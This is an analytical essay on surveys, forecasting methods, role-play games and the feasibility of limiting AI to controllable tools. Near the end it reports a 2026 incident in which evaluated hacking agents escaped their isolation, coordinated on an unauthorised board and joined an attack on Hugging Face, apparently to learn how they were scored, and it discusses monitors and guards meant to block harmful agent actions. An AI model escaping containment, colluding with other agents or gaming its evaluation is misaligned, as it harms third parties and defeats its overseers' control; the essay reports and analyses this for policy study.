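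The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The survey used online panels that people join voluntarily and had a stated margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. When the alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

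The institute found the same pattern with local data centres. 57% of voters preferred a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules. Support fell to 38% when the alternative included safety rules, although the wording of the ban was the same. The share who "support a ban" depends heavily on the alternatives presented. Denkenberger's voters had 20 alternatives to a ban on agents, and the experts in *AI Pathways* may have been comparing tool AI mainly with an unregulated race.

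These results are evidence against firm public support for tool AI, since most voters would let developers go beyond today's systems under the right rules. However, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Both figures come from agree-or-disagree statements, which tend to inflate agreement, and neither statement mentioned a downside. A voter who wants an off switch might object if it delayed a medicine.

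### Too fast, but compared with what?

Survey results on the pace of AI are more consistent. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% were content with the pace, 2% thought it too slow and 16% weren't sure. In a May poll by the Economist and YouGov, 71% said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

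Concern seems to have grown since GPT-4 was the leading model. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 30% found the pace of AI development fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were unsure, which leaves about half who thought it too fast. The questions were not identical, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want AGI in 2035 instead of 2028, or may never want it. People's stated priorities suggest that many want AI's benefits without giving up control. In the October poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most said the same of growing the economy, about half of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it, and are optimistic about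 scientific advances from AI.

Competition with China sways voters less than politicians might expect, at least when pollsters ask them to choose between it and caution. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording somewhat favored caution, since few people would say they opposed care. Pollsters could have posed a harder choice by adding that a careful approach was likely to put China ahead.

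The polls also differ on which Americans worry most. The AI Policy Institute found concern rising with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. The Associated Press and NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. The two organisations used different questions and kinds of sample, and either could explain the difference. All these surveys also cover only the United States, but a lasting limit on AI would need support in several countries.

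### Why some people would choose AGI or superintelligence

People who prefer AGI point out that delaying it could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that medicine may one day cure. If AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, mostly of people who had no say in the decision. A delay that keeps society's options open doesn't do so for the people who die before it ends. Someone with a fatal illness may reasonably accept a greater risk from AGI than a healthy person would.

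In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 70% said the same of faster economic growth. Growth compounds, so an economy that grows by 5% a year instead of 2% will be about 1.8 times as large after 20 years. In a poor country, that difference could determine whether most families have clean water and a doctor.

Supporters of tool AI reply that tools would bring many of the same cures, so waiting for AGI would mean only the additional deaths that tools could not prevent. If tools could prevent two-thirds of the deaths that AGI would, the toll of waiting in the example falls from six million lives a year to two million, which is still a great many. The argument depends largely on how much medical progress needs systems that work without people, and no scenario or survey can settle that.

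Some advocates also think that present systems pose little danger. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Denkenberger's forum poll, had voted for the least restrictive position of anyone at that point. He thought existing AI was about as risky as smartphones, or less so, and favoured leaving development largely unregulated for now. Once agents become much more capable, he would use liability law and give AI systems economic rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. This is almost the opposite of tool AI, because he would manage independent agents through the law instead of keeping them dependent.

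The argument for superintelligence rests partly on the dangers that people already face without it. Denkenberger gave a hypothetical case in which nuclear war, pandemics and other causes unrelated to AI carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year. Building superintelligence now would probably end those dangers, but would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe itself. Waiting ten years would add about 1% from the other causes, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk from AI below about 9%.

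The result depends on what happens in those ten years. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, guessed that tool AI would raise the other risks, for example by making it easier to build biological weapons. If it raised them to 0.3% a year, waiting would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk from AI below about 7%. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would end the other dangers if it goes well. Someone who doubts that, or who thinks a decade of safety research could halve the risk from AI, would do the same calculation and decide to wait.

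### How to measure the preference properly

A better study would have the same people rate all three futures, in random order, after reading descriptions of equal length. A supporter of each future would write its description, and critics would check it. Researchers would also have to tell participants the chance that AGI or superintelligence ends in disaster, or ask them to estimate it. Otherwise someone might choose tool AI only because she expects the alternatives to go badly, when she might choose AGI if she believed it was safe.

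Each participant would read one version of the tool AI future, chosen at random, with four features varied independently.

| Feature | Versions | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 years, 20 years or permanent | Whether people want an interim stage or a lasting limit |
| Cost | Major cures arrive at the same time as with AGI, 2 years later or 5 years later | How much delay people accept |
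| Rivals | All major countries keep the limit, or one breaks it | Whether support depends on what others do |
| Wording | "Society builds tools" or "Governments ban AI agents" | Whether people like the outcome but reject the means |

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 versions. If Erkers is right, support should be high for limits of 5 and 20 years and lower for a permanent limit. If the wording explains Denkenberger's result, support should be lower when the word "ban" is used, whatever the duration.

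To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a change in support from 50% to 60%, researchers need about 385 people in each group they compare. Comparing the three durations, averaged over the other features, would take at least 1,155 people, an ordinary size for a national survey. Comparing all 36 versions separately would take nearly 14,000. For experts, the researchers could randomly sample people who publish at large machine learning conferences and report how many declined. If 385 took part and 92% preferred tools, the margin of error would be about 3 points, although a high refusal rate could bring back much of the bias of an invited panel.

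The answers would still be stated preferences. One way to attach a price is to give each participant a few extra dollars to keep or donate to a group working towards the future they chose. A few dollars is very little compared with a delayed cure or a lost job, but it would help separate people who care about the choice from those who were only being agreeable.

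## How scenarios are tested with forecasts and role-play

Researchers test a scenario by asking forecasters how likely particular events in it are, and by asking players to act for its governments and companies to see whether anyone makes the choices the story needs. A scenario comes without a probability, so researchers can't score it against events as they would a forecast.

### Why scenario writers leave out probabilities

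The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) did not assign likelihoods to its five scenarios because of the deep uncertainty about AI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there, instead of asking which was most probable. Probabilities for GO-Science's scenarios also would not have to add up to 100%, because the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and the world could pass from one into another.

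The usual objection is that readers will then supply their own probabilities. Suppose a retraining scheme gains £300 million if the labour market adapts to AI and wastes £100 million if the jobs disappear. The scheme is worth funding only if the chance of adaptation is above 25%, since 0.25 × 300 = 0.75 × 100. An official who funds it is acting as if the chance were above 25%, even if she never wrote a number down. She may have taken that estimate from whichever scenario was most vivid.

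Scenarios can also reflect their writers' own expectations. CFG estimated how AI would score in each scenario on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills. For "Take-off", the fastest scenario, it estimated a score of 1.21 at the end of 2025, the same as the median prediction on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On this measure, "Take-off" therefore began roughly where forecasters expected the real world to be.

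Planners don't need probabilities to justify a policy that does well in every scenario, but few such policies exist, and someone has to justify the cost of insuring against an unlikely future. A reasonable compromise is to forecast the events a scenario depends on without assigning a probability to the whole scenario.

### From a story to a question that someone can settle

To turn part of a scenario into a forecasting question, a writer picks a milestone, sets a date, and names the source that will settle the answer. CFG's nine yes-or-no conditions are already close to this form. One of them is that anyone can download the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. The question might be "Will such a model be publicly available by 31 December 2027, according to Epoch AI's database of notable models?" The date is an illustration, but CFG takes its own historical figures from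 that database. Without a named source, two people could disagree about how much computation the developer had used to train the same model.

Other conditions are harder to settle. It's not obvious who could certify that a "scalable alignment" method works once people can no longer check what the AI does. CFG's condition for an escalating race between the United States and China includes something measurable, such as investments of more than $10 billion, but it also requires that the governments be seeking a decisive advantage. A question writer would have to drop that motive or appoint judges to assess it, and either choice would slightly change the condition.

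Forecasters then give a probability and revise it. If a forecaster gives the open model a 40% chance of appearing within two years, and thinks it equally likely to appear at any time, the chance of no such model in two years is 60%. The chance of none in a single year is therefore √0.6, or about 77%. If a year passes without one, the forecast for the remaining year should fall to about 23%, even if there has been no news. A forecaster who still says 40% is claiming, perhaps without noticing, that the release has become more likely.

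The Foresight Institute arranged for Metaculus to publish questions based on key milestones in its two *AI Pathways* scenarios. It offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them. Erkers invited Denkenberger, for instance, to post his thoughts on capital dividend funds there. According to the *AI Pathways* home page, the competition ended in November 2025, but the questions remain open for forecasts until 2030.

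Paying for comments makes sense when the answers are years away, because the writers can learn from a good comment which step of their story fails and why. But a persuasive commenter may be a poor forecaster, and nobody will know until the questions close. The scenarios also run to 2035, so questions that close in 2030 can test only their first half. In the illustrative timeline for the dividend fund, a forecaster could learn by 2030 whether the fund had acquired its shares, but not whether the dividend would ever matter to a household.

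A milestone can also come true and provide little evidence about which future is coming. Suppose a forecaster gives tool AI a 10% chance. She thinks a national dividend fund has a 30% chance of existing by 2030 if the world is heading for tool AI, and a 25% chance if it isn't. If the fund appears, the odds of tool AI rise by a factor of 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, and her 10% becomes about 12%. If she instead gives a treaty on inspecting data centres a 40% chance if the world is heading for tool AI and 4% otherwise, the treaty would multiply the odds by ten and raise her 10% to about 53%. A tournament with fifty questions like the one about the fund could barely change forecasters' views of tool AI.

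### Finding the events that would change a forecast

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed for finding informative questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers tried it on the risk of human extinction from AI. A conditional tree is a simplified diagram of events in which each branch shows how the probability of a final outcome changes if an event does or doesn't happen.

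The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of prediction. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift this estimate significantly. In some cases, the 10% chance was conditional on an earlier event in the tree.

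The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact terms. One concerned the fear that AI systems might take over administrative power. It would resolve as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country did any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of citizens of voting age from taking part in a national election, or limiting internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months. Exact terms let people discuss the same event even if they disagree about whether 5% is the right figure.

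Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the chance of extinction would change if it happened or didn't. The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why both the size of the change and its probability matter. A forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Event A has a 1% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 60%, while Event B has a 40% chance and would raise it only to 16%.

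For her numbers to be consistent, her estimates with and without the event, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%. Her estimate therefore falls to about 9.5% if A doesn't happen and to 6% if B doesn't. On average, learning whether A happens would shift her estimate by about 1 percentage point (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5), while learning whether B happens would shift it by 4.8 points (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4). B is therefore the better question, even though A would change her estimate more if it happened.

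McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. They expressed each question's value as a percentage of the maximum possible. These are the top five of each kind:

| From the interviews | Value | Popular on platforms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
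| AI systems take away people's rights or access on a large scale | 3.55% | A long-standing bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Parity of human and machine intelligence | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computation | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten questions from the platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference. For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

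The comparison favours the method a little, since the platforms don't try to choose questions for their bearing on extinction, and people forecast the date of a breakthrough out of interest in the breakthrough itself. Only eight raters took part, and they made very quick judgements about remote and improbable events. The experts found questions about alignment more informative than the superforecasters did, but this may reflect the two groups' views on risk as much as their skills, since all the experts were highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. Even the best question reached only about 6% of the maximum, so no single event would come close to settling the matter for these sceptical forecasters.

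Still, a team writing about tool AI could borrow the procedure. The team would replace extinction with an outcome such as "in 2035, people direct all of the most capable AI systems", and ask interviewees which events before 2030 would change their estimate. However, McCaslin and colleagues found the process very laborious and recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

### An early attempt to combine scenarios and forecasts

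In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop that combined scenarios and forecasts. (It was also called "AI Pathways", but was separate from the Foresight Institute's project.) The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 based on two broad uncertainties. The first was how fast AI would take off and whether one actor or several would lead. The second was whether laboratories and countries would cooperate or compete.

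Experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the group ranked them. For the top twenty or so, participants looked for US government policies and joint steps by leading laboratories that might affect them, and the organisers wrote forecasting questions. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster then answered the questions.

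In one set of forecasts about AI hardware policies, the median chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on the policy. An actor counted as being at the forefront if its training run came within a factor of ten of the run that produced transformative AI. Forecasts like these are useful for testing policies because they put a number on the claim that a policy matters. But only five or six people answered the average question, so one or two of them changing their minds could have closed much of a gap like this, and Metaculus warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative. A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate cause and effect. Governments might find it easier to control hardware when few companies are competitive, so a policy could coincide with fewer actors at the forefront even if it had no effect.

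One group also wrote a full story for the scenario "Pause Perdures". In it, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. In 2026 terrorists use a model of that level to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty that bans training runs above roughly 10²⁸ operations. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025. But in the story, China has not trained a model as good as GPT-4 by the time of the pause, whereas GO-Science notes that Chinese developers have ended America's uncontested lead since DeepSeek's release of January 2025. This error matters to the plot because China joins the treaty in return for access to computing hardware, and a China with strong models of its own could ask for much more.

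### What six likely conditions add up to

If a scenario needs six independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%. But conditions in a good scenario are rarely independent, because the writer has chosen events that lead to one another. Suppose the first condition, if it holds, raises the chance of each of the other five to 95%, and nothing else connects them. The chance of all six is then 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or 62%. If each of the other five still has an 80% chance overall, its chance must fall to 20% when the first condition fails (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%). The connection therefore makes it more likely that all six conditions hold, but also more likely that none of them do.

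If each of a scenario's six conditions is forecast at 80%, the chance that all six hold could still be anything from 0 to 80%, depending on how the conditions are connected. It can't be higher than 80% because the whole scenario can't be more likely than one of its parts. It could be zero because each condition has a 20% chance of failing, and if those failures rarely overlap, at least one condition could fail in every possible outcome.

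Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving the chance of the first condition, then the chance of the second assuming the first has happened, and so on. Multiplying these answers gives the chance of the whole story, whether or not the conditions are independent. If all six answers are 80%, the result is 26%. Anyone who collects such forecasts therefore has to specify whether each answer should assume that the earlier conditions have happened.

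A long scenario has far more than six conditions. If it has 50 independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about half of one percent. Yet psychology experiments have found that detail can make a story more convincing. *AI 2027* dates its events to the month and will almost certainly get some details wrong, but most of them could change without affecting the outcome. Whether AI speeds up AI research matters far more than whether the Chinese theft happens in February or June. It is therefore more useful for readers to identify and forecast the few conditions that the rest of the scenario depends on.

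The kind of future a story describes can also be much more likely than the exact story. If there were four mutually exclusive routes to a tool AI world, each with a 10% chance, tool AI would have a 40% chance even though each route was unlikely.

### How a role-play exercise works

Forecasts treat the choices of governments and companies as events to predict, while role-play exercises have people make those choices. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares ways of studying where AI may lead. He points out that surveys show what people think but not why, and that experts' predictions suffer from partial perspectives and hidden feedback. He considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic and draw on data and several disciplines.

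Avin also helped create Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI. It grew out of an unstructured exercise he tried in July 2017 with Michael Page and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later contributed to the Foresight Institute's tool AI scenario. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* says the game is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions, and lists five versions for different audiences, including a board game and an online role-play.

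There are usually four teams. The briefing slides in Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* name them as the USA, China, Tencent and Alphabet, and ask players to act as those actors might. A typical game has 8 to 12 players. It takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), although organisers can finish an abbreviated version in about three. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, explain the rules. A turn goes roughly like this:

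1. The teams negotiate with one another, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and decides which AI research to pursue. It may keep either choice secret.
3. All the teams commit themselves before they learn what the others have chosen.
4. A facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Dice settle many of the contested actions.
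5. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including any harm from new AI products, and the next turn begins.

Research moves up two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI that learns by acting in complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, teams can build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either an AGI that pursues goals as an agent or "comprehensive AI services", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that together do what an AGI would do. The services are fairly close to tool AI, so the game includes very capable tools, but teams reach them through the same race as AGI.

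When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll decides whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), three independent systems would all be safe only 51% of the time, so even a team that trusts its own engineers may have good reason to want fewer competitors.

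### What organisers report about racing and cooperation

Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Technology companies almost always raced one another when research was public. In most games, governments raced through companies by funding them or buying their services. In a large minority, governments competed directly, often after nationalising companies. Companies close to transformative AI tended to ignore safety until the very end, or tried to get governments to pay for it.

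Races often ended in negotiations, but with little time left, the teams usually failed to find terms that both the American and Chinese sides could accept. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with significant research resources was not. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to keep it from finishing.

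Some findings were less predictable. The facilitators noticed that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, possibly because others can see an army grow. Governments that had acted firmly on AI safety in early turns sometimes lost interest later. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, spent years building trust, and agreed treaties with thorough verification, but even these games typically ended with a roll of the dice.

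These patterns rest more on recollection than on measurement. The three facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they reconstructed the patterns from those forms, some client reports, and memory. Their impressions are not independent, because they exchanged lessons while the games were going on. They also acknowledge that all three of them had helped design the game.

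### Choices under pressure, and rules that decide them

A game can reveal things that an interview would miss. If an interviewer asks an executive whether her company would keep to a treaty on AI research, she will probably say yes. In the game, after she has signed the treaty, a rival may be one turn away from transformative AI, and she can order research that nobody else at the table will see. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the Microsoft team signs a treaty not to advance the frontier until the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. Players also have to respond to moves they didn't expect. The games work better face to face, where the facilitators found players more engaged and inventive, partly because teammates argued with each other.

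But players don't risk losing a real company or war, and the online version gave teams formal victory conditions. Players who want to win may cheat more readily than real executives, who risk prison, or less readily than executives with billions at stake. The game can show that a treaty creates a temptation to cheat, but the share of games in which someone gave in is not an estimate of how often governments would.

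The rules also reflect the designers' assumptions, so some of the reported findings are partly circular. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. They also report that nationalising AI companies was harder in the United States than in China, but facilitators made American teams that tried it pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or lawsuits from the company. These assumptions may be realistic, but repeating the game 43 times doesn't add evidence for them.

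Other results owe more to the ideas players brought with them. The facilitators presented China and its technology company as separate teams, yet the two usually sat together and planned their turns jointly without being told to. Of the games with a known location, most took place in Britain and none in China, so this result reflects how people in Britain, the United States and a few other countries imagine Chinese companies behave. An interview might have revealed the same belief, but it would not have shown that people would act on it for a whole afternoon.

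Role-play has shaped scenarios as well as tested them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on such exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project has its own tabletop game. If a game helped produce a scenario, a second group that reaches the same outcome under the same rules provides only weak support for it.

One way to separate the effects of the rules from those of the players is to change a single rule and play again. The designers of Intelligence Rising came close to such a test in 2023, when they added a "policy tree" based on recent research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games with the policy tree out of their analysis. In the games they did analyse, players in government roles struggled to think of inventive policies. If players did much better with the policy tree, the earlier failures would be better evidence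 of how hard it is to invent laws in a few minutes than of how governments behave.

In a similar test for tool AI, all the teams would start under an agreement to build only systems that people direct. In half the games, inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a secret attempt to build AGI, and in the other half a 30% chance. If teams broke the agreement about equally often in both halves, anyone writing a scenario that relied on inspections would have to explain what else kept governments and companies from cheating.

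## Whether a tool AI future is feasible

A real tool AI future could fail well before anyone had the chance to cheat on an agreement to build only tools, as players in a game might. Engineers might find that the most useful systems are autonomous. Companies might refuse to give those systems up, and governments might never write a limit into law. Even a society that overcame these obstacles would have to keep the limit for years and then lift it by choice, rather than because somebody had broken it. Keep The Future Human, the website for Aguirre's essay, calls his measures politically feasible and possible with today's technology, "but only if we act decisively today". He published the essay in March 2025. By the end of 2026, companies had deployed many more agents, and the main American agreement on AI safety was voluntary.

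### Benefits without much autonomy

The technical premise of the Foresight Institute's scenario is a choice to scale "tools, not agents". Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such a choice wouldn't last. One of his reasons is that a company that lets a program act without a person approving each step is faster, so it will tend to beat a competitor that requires approval.

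The other part of the argument applies even to people who only want answers. A learning system can do better if it chooses which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, which database to consult and how to change its own design. Developers can train it to make these choices with the same methods they use to train it to act in the world. If they prevent it from making them, the system will be slower and worse at thinking.

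Suppose a chemist wants to know the lowest of 1,000 possible doses at which a compound becomes toxic. A program that picks each test can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A program that learns from doses somebody else picked at random would probably need hundreds. Tallinn had told Karnofsky that a programmer could turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop. If Branwen is right, the programmer would have a reason to do so.

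Yet the program that picks doses is hardly dangerous, because it makes choices only within a very narrow domain. Eric Drexler builds on this point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes "comprehensive AI services". Developers would give each service a bounded task, with a budget and a deadline. Some services would design and test others, so AI research could speed up without any single system having plans of its own. A translation service may search hard for the right word, but it has no use for money or influence once the page is finished. Drexler doesn't deny that people could build general agents, but he thinks they could achieve very high capability without them.

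Someone still has to combine the services. If a person does it, she becomes the slowest part of the process, and her employer has a reason to replace her with a coordinating program. Drexler's reply therefore answers the part of Branwen's argument about thinking better than the part about speed.

In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation accidentally tested part of Drexler's picture. The agents had a bounded task, but it did not confine them. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents and believed it had isolated them from one another. METR's investigation, published in August, reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

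A defender of Drexler can answer that these agents were general-purpose, came from one developer and had wide freedom to act on computers. Drexler recommends specialised services, and says developers can prevent collusion by using systems that differ in training and information. That is a fair answer, but his safeguards also depend on keeping systems apart, which OpenAI thought it had done.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern machine learning, wants to build AI that has no agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first generates theories to explain the available data. The second answers questions by weighing those theories, and reports how uncertain each answer is. Neither part has goals in the world or any means of acting on it. In June 2025, Bengio founded a nonprofit,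 LawZero, to develop the idea.

Scientists could use such a system to interpret experiments and suggest new ones. It could also guard an agent that someone else built, by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking those with too high a chance. An earlier paper by Bengio and others, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), gives part of the mathematics. Several theories may fit the evidence but give different estimates of the danger, so the guard finds the plausible theory that predicts the most danger and uses its estimate as an upper bound.

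The bound holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers, and the paper leaves open how to turn the theorems into practical guardrails. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so neither paper shows that a non-agentic system can keep up with the best agents. The threshold for blocking also has to be very strict. If the guard allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could still do harm about once every 100 days.

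How much a society would lose without autonomy depends on the work. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years, seven of them for clinical trials and review. If tools halve the other three years, it arrives after 8.5 years. If agents cut those three years to three months, it arrives after 7.25. The agents save 15 months more than the tools do, because neither shortens the trials. (This leaves out medicines that only an autonomous system would ever find.)

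Tool AI is less suited to computer security, because an attacker's agents can do damage in seconds while a defender waits for approval. The defender could authorise a few actions in advance, such as disconnecting an infected machine. This would fit Aguirre's version of tool AI if someone could guarantee the limits, but not Karnofsky's, in which a tool only displays its results. The technical condition therefore looks plausible for science and medicine, but rather doubtful for work that requires quick action.

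### What companies would have to give up

Speaking to the podcast network TWiT in June 2025, Aguirre could still describe most AI systems as tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something". Fourteen months later, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year before.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is some reason to doubt the exact share. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", though Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to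 eight hours still needed human intervention.

AI's effect on profits is less clear than its adoption. McKinsey found that 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on operating profit, close to the share a year earlier. This slightly strengthens the case for tool AI, because limiting agents would disrupt firms least before they have reorganised around them. But that period may be short, and a bank that has dismissed its back-office staff can't easily return to a system that needs them.

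Aguirre's answer to companies is that tool AI "would still be an enormous industry". According to Keep The Future Human, even with caps on computation, developers would need huge amounts of specialised hardware to train and run smaller models. They would compete to make those models better and more specialised, and there would be at least as much room for start-ups as now.

That may be true of the industry as a whole but not of its leading firms. Anthropic was worth $900 billion at its latest funding round in the spring of 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Investors who pay that price probably expect systems that replace a good deal of paid work. Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has acknowledged that AI companies operate within incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (quoted in Wagman, 2026).

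Aguirre therefore wants to use liability to change the incentives. He discussed it, along with trade-offs and feasibility, in a podcast where the Foresight Institute asked him to stress-test its tool AI scenario. He returned to liability in *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays published in May 2026, which the Future of Life Institute describes as a response to races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. According to the announcement, which Donline (2026) reposted as a signatory of a related declaration, the series offers an "autonomy-responsibility framework" that gives companies a market reason to prefer controllable tools.

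Liability rules can determine whether a company chooses a tool or an agent. Suppose an agent would save a company $50 million a year more than a tool whose suggestions an employee approves, but has a 2% yearly chance of doing $4 billion of damage, an expected cost of $80 million a year. Under strict liability, the company pays for the damage whether or not it was careless, so it chooses the tool. If victims have to prove negligence and succeed in one case out of four, the expected cost falls to $20 million and the company chooses the agent. Negligence is hard to prove when an agent adapts to its users, because nobody can tell which part of a decision was the machine's.

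Liability works less well for the disasters that worry Aguirre most. If the agent has a 0.01% chance each year of doing $4 trillion of damage, the expected cost to society is $400 million a year. But a company worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected cost is $10 million a year, and it will choose the agent. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount an insurer could pay. Beyond that, governments would have to control who may build or use the system, which is why Aguirre combines liability with limits on access and caps on computation. *A Better Path* also proposes "tiered assurance", in which oversight becomes stricter as a system's capability and risk increase.

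Someone then has to decide how autonomous a product is. The European technology policy think tank interface proposes five levels of autonomy. At the first two, an agent does narrow tasks under substantial supervision, and its user remains largely liable. At the third and fourth, responsibility begins to shift to developers, and at the fifth, developers bear more of it because the user has little control. The scheme would help courts assign responsibility according to how much control each party had.

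Developers could be tempted to add an "approve" button to every step, since the product might then count as a tool and leave the employer using it with the liability. A tired employee who clicks the button 400 times a day is not really supervising anything, so a regulator would have to test how often users catch a planted error instead of accepting the button as proof of control.

Companies are therefore unlikely to limit the autonomy of their AI systems on their own, though many might accept a rule that also bound their competitors. In the Intelligence Rising games, companies mostly raced until governments stopped them, and the evidence so far suggests that real companies behave similarly.

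### Laws that somebody can check

Support for limits on AI is easy to find. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. The individuals included Bengio, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and the political opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, more than eight in ten favoured human oversight of AI. The institute campaigns for such oversight, and the survey asked people to choose between opposing statements, so it is better evidence that people sympathise with oversight than that they would give something up for it.

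Laws have come more slowly. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a bill that would require large AI companies to report their models' catastrophic risks and undergo an independent audit every year. Future of Life Institute's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* called it the strongest such bill in America. Transformer argued that opponents of federal regulation had helped bring it about, because federal inaction gives states more room to act. But an audit requirement doesn't stop a company from building an autonomous system, and state laws don't bind laboratories in China.

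The attack on Hugging Face might have changed this. It gave legislators a real case in which a developer lost control of its agents, and OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks. But a pause that a company sets and ends by itself is far from a lasting limit. The incident also showed how hard a lasting limit would be to enforce. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If a developer learns of an incident from the victim, a foreign inspector is unlikely to learn of it sooner.

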